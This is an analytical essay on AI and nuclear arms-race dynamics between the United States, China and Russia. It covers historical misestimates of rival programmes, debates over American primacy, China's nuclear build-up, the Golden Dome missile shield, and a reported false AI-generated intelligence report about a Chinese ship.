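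But a dominant state can also make demands on its friends. The Pentagon intends to guarantee American military and commercial access to Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally. In its section on the Western Hemisphere, the White House writes that agreements with other countries "must be sole-source contracts for our companies", especially with the countries that depend most on the United States, because Washington has the most leverage over them. A government that depended on American AI for its armed forces or public services would have reason to expect similar treatment.

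Several governments are therefore joining the American camp while building their own capacity. The European Union takes part in Pax Silica, and in February 2025 it launched a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. India signed the San Francisco Declaration and also funds its own AI models and computing power. Colby welcomes European rearmament because it frees American forces for Asia, but a Europe that can defend itself can also refuse more of what Washington asks.

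Pax Silica currently does not bind its members, so a government can join and still run the open-weight models that Chinese companies publish. Stricter export rules, such as the one on data centres, would make it harder to do both. Some countries might then decide that belonging to the American camp is not worth the restrictions.

The table sets out each position as its holders state it. Gao's remark appears there as an unofficial view.

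| State | Stated aim | Main instrument | What it says it will not accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | To lead the world in AI and keep a favourable military balance in Asia, without dominating China | Denial defence along the First Island Chain, rapid military use of AI, chip export controls, Pax Silica | Another state's global domination, or Chinese hegemony in the Indo-Pacific |
| **China** | A modern, "intelligentized" military and a leading part in AI governance, without seeking hegemony | Military build-up, open models, its proposed AI organisation, control of rare earths | Closed technology blocs and the pursuit of absolute military advantage; in Gao's unofficial view, any country's AI dominance |
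| **Russia** | Strategic parity with the United States and no foreign monopoly in AI | Nuclear forces | Attacks that would disable its nuclear retaliation |
| **The nine partners in the San Francisco Declaration** | Secure supply chains for AI | Joint action with the United States | Economic coercion, and theft or smuggling of sensitive AI technology |

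## How estimates of the rival's programme feed the race

A government can't learn from published strategies how far a rival's secret work has progressed, so its planners race against an estimate, which can be badly wrong. In the 1940s the United States hurried to build an atomic bomb before Germany, which had stopped trying to build one. Around 1960 it hurried to match a Soviet missile force that barely existed.

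### Why mistakes lean towards alarm

Suppose a state doesn't know whether its rival is racing. If it races and the rival isn't, it wastes 1 unit. If it holds back and the rival is racing, it loses 9 units. If *p* is the chance that the rival is racing, the state does better to race when 9*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 10 per cent. More generally, it should race when *p* > *A*/(*A* + *F*), where *A* is the loss from racing when the rival isn't and *F* is the loss from holding back when the rival is. A government can therefore sensibly race while believing that its rival probably isn't racing.

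Problems start when other people take a decision to prepare for a threat as a sign that the threat is likely. An official asking a legislature for money has little reason to mention that the threat has a one in ten chance of being real. Analysts also have a career incentive to exaggerate, because they can expect an inquiry if they miss a threat, but if they exaggerate one they can always argue that the resulting build-up deterred the rival.

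The calculation also treats the rival's programme as fixed, so planners who rely on it will race too readily. If a false alarm has an even chance of provoking a real race, and that race would bring a loss of 9, the expected loss from a false alarm rises from 1 to 5.5 and the threshold for racing rises from 10 to about 38 per cent.

Secrecy makes matters worse because it forces analysts to estimate what a rival could build instead of what it is building. Even a halt in publication can cause alarm. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission. He correctly guessed that the two countries were secretly working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet programme.

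Estimates sometimes understate a rival's progress. In July 1949 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, and the Soviets tested one the following month. But a surprise like that gives analysts another reason to guess high next time.

### The German bomb

Fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. German chemists discovered fission in December 1938, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that the discovery might lead to extremely powerful bombs. Germany had excellent physicists and had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Even a small chance that Hitler would get the bomb first justified a large effort.

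Germany gave up on a full-scale atomic bomb programme in 1942. Early that year the army, which had run much of the research, decided it could not produce a weapon in time to affect the war. In June the physicist Werner Heisenberg briefed the armaments minister, Albert Speer, who afterwards supported only modest work, mainly on a reactor that never sustained a chain reaction. Meanwhile, the US Army took over the American bomb programme that summer, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project employed more than 120,000 people. It cost about $2 billion, roughly a thousand times what Germany spent.

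British intelligence had concluded by early 1944 that Germany had no large-scale programme. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, later wrote that he had to assume a full German effort until he had positive knowledge to the contrary. He got that knowledge in November 1944, when an American intelligence mission called Alsos found the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon.

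The project did not slow down. Goudsmit recalled saying that the United States would now have no need to use its bomb, and an army officer replying that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because he thought the work no longer had a reason, but almost everyone else stayed. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August.

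Fear of Germany explains why the race began, but not why it continued after that fear had ended. By then the project had acquired other purposes. Its supervising committee had discussed a Japanese target as early as May 1943, and in March 1945 American bombers wrecked a uranium plant at Oranienburg, near Berlin, mainly to keep it out of Soviet hands.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket designed to carry a warhead to the United States. American intelligence agencies then tried to forecast how many intercontinental missiles the Soviets would deploy.

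| Date of the estimate | What the agencies expected |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes, some time between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | 100 missiles possible in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or at the latest 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers already in place |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers already in place |
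| **Actual number in 1961** | **About four launchers** |

The 1958 forecast of how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would have in 1961 was more than a hundred times too high. It described what Soviet industry could achieve, but many readers took it as a prediction of what the Soviet government would do. The rocket that launched Sputnik was a poor weapon because crews needed hours to prepare it on a huge exposed pad, so Soviet leaders deployed very few and waited for a better missile.

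The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, hid this weakness by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The United States could not disprove the boast because its spy planes had photographed only part of the country before the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. Domestic interests also affected the estimates. The US Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, argued for higher estimates than the other agencies, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, argued for lower ones. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

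Photographs from the first spy satellites had largely settled which side was ahead by September 1961. It had been the United States, as the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan notes in its summary of a recent article on the dangers of AI in military intelligence. The United States had around 60 intercontinental missiles by the end of 1961 and went on to deploy 1,054.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

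American companies began warning of a Chinese AI programme almost a decade ago. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up, according to a New Yorker report cited in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch.

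Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*. Rendall and colleagues quote his broader claim that American actors have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance. He doesn't deny that the countries compete. In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that China had announced ambitious goals for leadership in AI, but they also treated the language of a race as a danger in itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the existing race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

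Many of the people who warn about China have something to gain. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a California bill on AI safety testing would let China take the lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that OpenAI has used the race to argue against copyright rules. The investor Kevin O'Leary has used it to defend data centres while facing local opposition to one he plans in Utah.

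*The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, the Common Dreams opinion article that reports O'Leary's remark, goes too far in concluding that the Chinese threat is nothing more than a manipulation. People who sell protection against a danger can still be right about it, and officials with no product to sell were also convinced of the threat. Transformer cites an Axios report that senior members of the Biden administration said in private that they calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead in AI.

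An estimate of China's progress can also affect American safety work directly. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party (Bauschard 2026, *The Race to What?*). Under this rule, if analysts cut their estimate of the lead from three months to one, the time available for caution falls by two-thirds.

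The Chinese government's own plans mostly support Ó hÉigeartaigh. The AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive blueprint for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer found no concerted effort by Beijing to centralise computing power. The Transformer article's author is writing a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so these points don't come from an independent observer, but anyone can check the plans.

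The evidence against his view comes mostly from companies and banks. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, presented a roadmap to superintelligence in which AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf and finally improves itself. Alibaba had already committed 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, to AI and cloud computing over three years. The state-owned Bank of China has announced 1 trillion yuan of support for the AI industry. Beijing has also warned its AI leaders against travelling to the United States.

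Wu's roadmap deserves the same scepticism as Altman's warning. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and Wu gave the speech at its annual cloud conference. The money is better evidence than the speech, but cloud data centres also serve online shops and banks. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese developer Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has invested in OpenAI.

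Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument has a weakness too, because a story can be true regardless of who promotes it. A Chinese government racing in secret would also avoid talking about superintelligence, so official silence doesn't show whether China is racing. How China uses its chips, researchers and money is better evidence.

### Evidence that could settle it

| Evidence | If China were racing to superintelligence | If China mainly wanted AI throughout its economy | What China appears to be doing |
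|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing power** | It would concentrate chips in a few sites for very large training runs | It would leave them spread among companies and regions | No concerted effort to centralise |
| **Openness** | Leading developers would stop releasing their best models | They would keep releasing models for others to build on | Leading developers still release many models |
| **Researchers** | The state would isolate them and stop them publishing | They would travel and publish fairly freely | Many still publish, but Beijing discourages travel to the United States |
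| **Foreign chips** | It would buy all it could get | It might accept slower progress to help Chinese chipmakers | Mixed: regulators discouraged some Nvidia purchases in 2025, while buyers still seek restricted chips |
| **Money** | The state would fund a few frontier laboratories | It would fund adoption in many industries | Broad support for the whole industry |

Computing power is the most useful of these signs because it is the hardest to hide. Training the largest models takes a great deal of electricity and many thousands of chips, and satellites can see the data centres. According to counts Bauschard cites, the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, though sources define the term differently. Openly released models are weaker evidence, since a developer could publish one model and keep a better one. But they let foreign researchers test Chinese systems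 directly, whereas Allied physicists could not test German reactors in 1943.

Bauschard also asks what China would be leading in. One country could have the best models while the other has more robots in its factories or better cyber defences. A planner can't tell which danger to prepare for from an estimate that China is simply "ahead" or "behind". Al Bayan reports that private developers produced more than 90 per cent of the most prominent advanced models in 2025 and that no comprehensive measure of their performance exists, which makes national totals hard to estimate.

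The evidence suggests that some Chinese companies want to build superintelligence, and that the state supports AI generously but has not organised a race to superintelligence. Discovering a large, secret concentration of chips would be the best reason to change that view.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

AI can also produce false estimates. In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report produced using AI falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN). Al Bayan dates the incident to 26 September, which can't be right, because CNN published the story on 18 September.

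The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* relays CNN's account that an analyst in US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot classified signals intelligence and public information, including details from a ship's manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report, which circulated through the military. Troops were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely and found the mistake.

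CNN relied on four unnamed people. One of them said that the report "almost started a war", but boarding the ship might have led only to a diplomatic crisis. The Defense Department neither confirmed nor denied the story, telling The Daily Beast, for *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, that it does not comment on specific intelligence reports.

People made similar mistakes before chatbots. In 1993 the United States insisted that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran, but inspectors in Saudi Arabia found none on board. AI made the 2026 error easier to make and probably harder to spot, since a polished report would have given readers little sign of how weak the evidence was. Some intelligence officials told CNN that rapid adoption of AI presses analysts to produce reports faster. The Pentagon wants that speed partly because it fears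 falling behind China, so the race makes it easier to misjudge the rival.

The mistake concerned a cargo rather than China's AI programme, but the officials faced the same imbalance of risks, because missing a real shipment of nuclear components in wartime looked worse than stopping an innocent ship. They avoided a confrontation because they could check the report before the boarding began. A government that misjudged a rival's progress towards superintelligence might have to wait years for equally clear evidence of its mistake.

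### Can a false estimate come true?

The founders of the Manhattan Project feared a race with Germany, but the project could not provoke one because Germany didn't know about it. The Soviet Union knew through its spies. Stalin had a small bomb programme during the war and made it a crash effort after Hiroshima. The mistaken estimate of Germany's programme had therefore helped to start a race with the Soviet Union.

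Fear of a missile gap came closer to creating one. Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in 1961, said in a 1967 speech that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He explained that planners had to prepare for the worst plausible case, and he said the later Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

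McNamara was arguing against another round of the race, so he had a reason to emphasise the reaction. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter later showed that the Pentagon had repeatedly underestimated Soviet missile deployments during the 1960s, which is evidence that exaggeration alone did not keep the race going. Moscow also had its own reasons to build, including its retreat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. American alarm probably sped up a Soviet programme that would have grown anyway.

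A false estimate of a rival's AI programme could come true through similar reactions. Export controls give China a stronger reason to develop its own chips, and talk of American dominance strengthens Chinese officials who want to race. The White House published its AI plan, which promised global dominance, three days before a major AI conference opened in Shanghai. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at the conference complained that the plan's first line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Alibaba presented its roadmap two months later, but the timing is weak evidence that it was reacting to the plan, since Chinese developers had talked about AGI well before then.

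Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story becomes widely accepted. They note that Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government wholly committed to the race would be unlikely to do. Beijing could take these sales as a sign that the contest is still limited.

But Chinese planners could become alarmed without misreading anything. American companies say openly that they are trying to build superintelligence, and the US government says that it wants to dominate AI. If the planners thought there was even a modest chance that this would give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, the same calculation that favoured an American race would lead them to favour racing too. Americans could then point to the Chinese programme as proof that their original warnings were right, and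 it would be hard to show that the warnings had helped to cause it.

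## Whether rivals accepted past military leads

Germany's lead in building an atomic bomb and the Soviet Union's lead in missiles were imaginary. The United States has held real leads or tried to build them, and its rivals' responses are the best evidence available on whether states would accept a winner. A rival accepts a lead only if it is able to challenge it and chooses not to. A weaker state may have no choice but to live with the lead while it works to catch up.

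### The American atomic monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, but it had just 13 in mid-1947 and 50 a year later, and crews had to assemble each one before use. In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They expected the attack to kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but not to force a surrender or keep the Soviet army out of western Europe. The monopoly therefore did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, even though the Soviet Union could not strike back at American cities.

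American leaders hoped that the bomb would make Moscow easier to deal with. When Secretary of State James Byrnes met the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in London in September 1945, Molotov joked about whether Byrnes had a bomb in his pocket, and the conference ended without agreement. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, but Moscow refused the terms. Washington later rejected suggestions from some officials that it attack while only the United States had the bomb. After Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, although none of them could carry an atomic bomb. Stalin lifted the blockade the following May, after an airlift kept the city supplied. The bomb may have discouraged him from attacking western Europe, but nobody has shown that he planned to attack.

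Stalin responded to the American lead by setting up a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. He put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge, though the country had just lost some 27 million people in the war. The historian David Holloway writes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin told the programme's leaders that Hiroshima had destroyed the balance and that a Soviet bomb would remove a great danger. Hundreds of thousands of people, many of them prisoners, mined uranium and built plants. The physicists copied the American plutonium bomb using information from the spy Klaus Fuchs, which Holloway thinks saved them one or two years.

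Holloway also concludes that the monopoly probably made Stalin more careful about using force, because he feared a war, but made him less willing to compromise, because he feared looking weak.

Even Britain, an ally that had worked on the wartime bomb, refused to rely on the American monopoly. Congress ended the sharing of atomic secrets in 1946. That year the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told his colleagues that Britain needed a bomb with a Union Jack on it, partly because he did not want any later foreign secretary to be talked to as the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, had talked to him. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952.

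The United States kept a large lead in warheads after 1949, and in 1962 it had roughly eight times as many as the Soviet Union. Yet President Kennedy secretly agreed that year to withdraw American missiles from Turkey to end the Cuban missile crisis, because even a few Soviet warheads would have been a catastrophe. Soviet leaders kept building weapons, and agreed to limit their long-range missiles only in 1972, when they had caught up in numbers and could be confident of retaliating.

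### Missile defence and the treaty against it

The same negotiations produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which followed the reasoning that leads Jervis to count a shield over cities as an offensive weapon. Soviet leaders had to be persuaded of this. In 1967 Premier Alexei Kosygin told President Johnson that defences saved lives and that limiting offensive missiles mattered more. The treaty let each country defend two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, and the United States closed its only one in 1976.

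For thirty years the two governments agreed not to seek a lead in missile defence, but they kept building offensive weapons. The Soviet stockpile nearly tripled between 1972 and 1986, which is a good reason to doubt that American defences are the main cause of rivals' arsenals. The treaty made it less risky to stop building, but Soviet leaders had other reasons to continue.

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which aimed to make nuclear weapons obsolete. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, accused him of trying to disarm the Soviet Union. At Reykjavik in 1986 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing to abolish all their ballistic missiles, but the talks collapsed when Reagan refused to confine SDI to the laboratory for ten years. Washington spent about $30 billion on the programme over a decade and deployed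 nothing. According to *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump*, a summary of a Bloomberg report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, high costs, technical difficulties and weak political support ended the programme.

Some Americans credit SDI with bankrupting the Soviet Union. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, studied Soviet documents for *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017) and found little support for this. Soviet planners quickly saw that they did not need their own missile shield, and worked instead on missiles that could get past an American one and weapons to destroy its satellites. Podvig concludes that SDI complicated arms control and that some of the Soviet projects to counter it continued after it ended.

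By 2000 the United States wanted a much smaller shield against countries such as North Korea. Russia was reluctant to revise the treaty to allow it, the American Institute of Physics reported that year. The council of the American Physical Society thought the tests planned before President Clinton's decision on deployment would "fall far short" of proving the system could work. Clinton postponed the decision. His successor, George W. Bush, withdrew from the treaty in June 2002, and by 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California.

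Russia's first response was mild. President Vladimir Putin called the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia. His government abandoned START II, a treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, and signed a looser one. In March 2018 he unveiled weapons designed to get around missile defences, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, a nuclear-powered torpedo and Avangard, a glider that manoeuvres towards its target at very high speed. He presented them as a response to the 2002 withdrawal. Avangard grew out of Soviet work begun in the 1980s in response to SDI, an American project that had ended a quarter of a century before Putin's announcement.

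Russia's fear looks exaggerated when 44 interceptors are compared with more than a thousand deployed warheads. Planners often assume that four interceptors would be fired at each warhead, in which case the United States could engage only 11. The defence could matter much more to China, which had only about 20 missiles that could reach the continental United States when the United States left the treaty in 2002. If an American first strike had destroyed half of them, 44 interceptors could in principle have engaged all the rest.

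### The argument about American primacy

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, no state came close to matching American conventional forces. In the early 2000s the United States accounted for more than 40 per cent of the world's military spending, and its leaders wanted to keep their lead. A Pentagon planning draft that leaked in 1992 made preventing the rise of a new rival the first objective. In 2002 Bush declared that American forces would be strong enough to dissuade other states from trying to equal them. The United States meanwhile enlarged NATO eastwards and fought wars in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

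Waltz had argued for decades that states balance against concentrated power, and he expected them to do so again. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) he called a world with one great power the least durable arrangement. He argued that a dominant state tends to take on too many tasks abroad, and that even if it behaves with restraint, weaker states will worry about what it may do later. This is a commitment problem, because the dominant state cannot credibly promise to stay restrained. He listed the European Union, China, Japan and eventually Russia as candidates to restore a balance but declined to say when one would form.

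In *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993), Christopher Layne predicted that American predominance would give way to several great powers between 2000 and 2010. He reasoned from two earlier cases, France under Louis XIV and Victorian Britain, in which new great powers rose in response to a state far ahead of the others.

William Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, replied that the size of the lead changes the incentives. Balancing makes sense when a coalition has a reasonable chance of matching the leader. Once the gap passes a certain threshold, challenging the leader is no longer worthwhile, and second-rank states do better by cooperating with it or staying out of its way. He thought the United States had passed this threshold because it was the first leader to be ahead in economic, military and technological power at the same time. Geography also protected its lead, because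 the other major powers were close together in Europe and Asia. Any that armed against the distant United States would alarm its neighbours first, and those neighbours might well turn to Washington. Wohlforth thought American primacy could last as long as the Cold War had.

*Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), by Jack Levy and William Thompson, examines when great powers formed alliances against the leading power over five centuries. In Europe, coalitions often formed against the strongest land power. In the global maritime system, other great powers formed fewer and smaller alliances against the leading sea power as it grew stronger, and they allied with it more often than against it. Levy and Thompson explain the difference by arguing that a state with a dominant army can conquer its neighbours, while a sea power mostly wants access to markets and has little ability to take other great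 powers' territory.

Their count includes alliances but not arms build-ups, a serious gap because China has responded to American power mostly by building up its own forces. Their explanation is still useful here. Great powers tolerated Britain and the United States partly because neither could occupy their homelands. They would have less reason to tolerate a state that could disarm them from a distance, whatever its geography.

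Events since 1999 fit Wohlforth's argument better than Layne's. By 2010 no state had matched the United States, and no coalition had formed against it. Russia and China have drawn closer, announcing a friendship without limits in February 2022, but they have not promised to defend each other. Neighbours have reacted to both much as Wohlforth predicted. Finland and Sweden, for example, joined NATO after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Waltz declined to say when his prediction would come true, so these events do not refute it, but it is also hard to test.

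China is now the strongest evidence for Layne's side. La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Chine dépense plus que les États-Unis en achats d'armements* (2026) reports an estimate by the Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington defence consultancy, that China overtook the United States in buying military equipment in 2022 and spent $158 billion in 2024, compared with $152 billion by the United States. Other researchers object that the estimate depends on adjusting Chinese costs for purchasing power, since Beijing does not publish detailed prices. Total American military spending was still almost three times China's in 2025, at $954 billion compared with $336 billion. If the consultancy is right, clear American superiority in new weapons lasted about thirty years. Wohlforth thought it could last longer, while Layne expected it to end much sooner.

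### Lieber and Press on nuclear primacy

Wohlforth's argument mostly concerned conventional and economic power. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press (2006), in *The End of MAD?*, asked whether the United States could also escape mutual assured destruction, or MAD, in which each side could still retaliate after a nuclear first strike. They modelled a surprise American strike on Russia's long-range nuclear forces. Russia had 58 per cent fewer intercontinental missiles and 80 per cent fewer missile submarines than the Soviet Union had in its last days. Russia's submarines seldom went to sea, its mobile missiles spent most of their time in garrison, and its warning radar network had gaps. The United States had meanwhile made its submarine-launched missiles accurate enough to destroy silos.

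In the model, the strike had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and intercontinental missile, even if American weapons were 20 per cent less accurate than Lieber and Press assumed. They considered China an easier target still, because its 18 missiles that could reach the continental United States stood in silos, unfuelled and without their warheads. They acknowledged that a real attack would involve many uncertainties and that nobody could guarantee its success. Their model also assumed a surprise attack. In a crisis, Russia would have sent its submarines to sea and its missile trucks into the forests, where they would have been much harder to destroy.

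If the United States did have nuclear primacy, it gained little from it. Russia invaded Georgia in 2008, and China did not soften its claim to Taiwan. Peter Flory, a Pentagon official, replied to Lieber and Press that the United States was not seeking a first-strike capability. The most successful part of their work was their forecast that Russia and China would build more missiles and submarines, put more warheads on each, and keep their forces on higher alert. Russia has since deployed new mobile missiles and submarines, and China has done most of what they listed.

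### Why China stopped tolerating American superiority

For decades China came closer than any other nuclear-armed rival to accepting American superiority. In 1957 Premier Zhou Enlai said that China's nuclear force should not be large. A year later Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs could destroy a country like West Germany. According to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026), which draws on Chinese-language sources, China aimed the force it built in the following decades mainly at the Soviet Union. Once the force could strike back at Soviet cities, Chinese leaders judged it sufficient and stopped producing material for more bombs. China had almost no capacity to retaliate against the United States, which its leaders then regarded as a near-ally.

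China's calm ended as its relationship with the United States changed. According to Zhang, Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary after 2011 and set the scale of its new force during Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015 and 2016. In 2019 China had roughly 290 warheads, most of them for missiles that could not reach the American mainland. By July 2026 it had about 620, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). Since 2020 it has also been building 320 silos for solid-fuelled missiles in three desert fields, with 120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin.

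Even the estimate of 620 warheads is uncertain. Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce the Pentagon's figure of more than 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to China's new silos. The Pentagon says that China has probably loaded more than 100 of these silos, but Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of widespread loading in commercial satellite images. A table in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) suggests that China may keep only about 34 warheads mounted on missiles and the rest in storage.

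The Pentagon projects that China will have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030. China added about 20 in 2025, according to estimates cited in El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*, so it would have to build about four times as fast to reach 1,000. American forecasts have been too high before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought that China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but the Pentagon counted only a little over 200 in 2020. In 2022 it projected 1,500 by 2035, but the Federation of American Scientists points out that the Pentagon has since stopped repeating that figure.

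A Chinese arsenal of 1,500 warheads would be less than half the size of the American stockpile of about 3,700, although American officials often describe the build-up as a bid for parity, which would challenge American primacy. Zhang argues that Chinese leaders still want a reliable ability to strike back, as they always have, and that American missile defences and precise weapons have increased the number of missiles they need for it. *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, written when China was first deploying road-mobile intercontinental missiles, had already described China's aim this way.

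The silos also fit this explanation, even though a silo cannot move and is therefore easier to hit than a truck. An attacker who aimed two warheads at each of the 320 silos would use 640, more than a third of the roughly 1,800 the United States has deployed, and some might hit empty silos. The fields are also beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles. Beijing is in effect making a disarming strike harder, much as Fearon expects threatened states to do.

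Survivability probably does not fully explain the build-up. Kristensen and colleagues also mention prestige and improvements in the Russian and Indian arsenals. A 2024 Carnegie Endowment study questions whether Beijing still wants only stability with the United States, given its growing interest in launching while under attack and its stated ambition to build a "powerful strategic deterrent capability system". A 2021 Carnegie Endowment commentary attributes the earlier restraint to a lack of immediate threats and to leaders' other priorities. On that reading, China tolerated American superiority because relations were good and money was short, conditions that were unlikely to last. Goldstein (2022), in *Raising the Minimum*, attributes the build-up partly to the sharp decline in relations, as well as to missile defence.

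Zhang's account can be tested, because it implies that the size of China's force will depend heavily on what the United States builds. If the United States limited its defences and China still built well over 1,000 warheads, the case for a defensive motive would be much weaker. China would also need new fissile material for a force that large. Kristensen and colleagues think existing stocks are enough for about 1,000 warheads, while Zhang considers material less of a constraint than others do.

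The Pentagon's 2025 report on China's forces concluded that their build-up was making the American homeland more vulnerable (Noury 2025, *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*). Some of that vulnerability is unavoidable if China is to be able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and an administration that will not accept it needs missile defenses.

### Golden Dome and weapons in orbit

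Trump ordered such a shield in January 2025 and soon named it Golden Dome. Earlier administrations had built defences against North Korea and relied on deterrence against Russia and China, but his order also covers missiles from "peer and near-peer" adversaries. The initial cost estimate was $175 billion. MeriTalk's *Sen King* reports that General Michael Guetlein, the programme's director, had raised it to $185 billion by March 2026 and moved the expected completion to 2035, seven years later than planned.

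The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system broadly matching Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Interceptors in orbit make up about 70 per cent of the purchase cost. The CBO's design has 7,800 of them, which could engage ten missiles at once, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. That is 780 interceptors and more than $70 billion for each missile engaged at the same time, and Yumen alone has 120 silos. The CBO did not estimate the cost of the Pentagon's own design, much of which is secret, and Guetlein disputes the comparison.

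The CBO's analysts expect that a large Russian or Chinese attack would get through Golden Dome. They consider the strategic consequences unclear because these depend on how capable an adversary thinks the shield is and how that adversary responds, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. In May 2025, Chinese and Russian leaders called the project "deeply destabilizing" in their *Joint Statement by the People’s Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Their main worry was the combination that Lieber and Press had described, a first strike followed by a shield that stops the weakened retaliation. They accused unnamed states of seeking "absolute strategic security" and promised to counter policies "aimed at achieving military superiority".

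A year later Xi and Putin repeated the complaint, calling Golden Dome "a clear threat to strategic stability", the South China Morning Post reported. Days earlier Xi had agreed with Trump in Beijing to build a relationship of strategic stability.

The two governments have their own reasons to exaggerate. Both are modernising their arsenals and benefit from blaming Washington, and Russia has long had a missile defence around Moscow. SCEEUS's *The end of nuclear arms control?*, from a Swedish research centre, notes that the 2025 statement cites no international document for its claim that offensive and defensive arms are inseparable. Two treaties did recognise the link, but the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and New START, which capped American and Russian deployed warheads, expired in February 2026. For the first time in decades, no agreement limits any of the three largest arsenals.

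Trump planned to press Xi and Putin for arms reductions at the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen. Xi agreed that nobody could win a nuclear war but has not accepted limits on his arsenal, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх в Китай*. China and Russia had already warned that the Golden Dome missile shield creates "hardly surmountable obstacles" to arms control, as Liang (2025) noted in the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique*.

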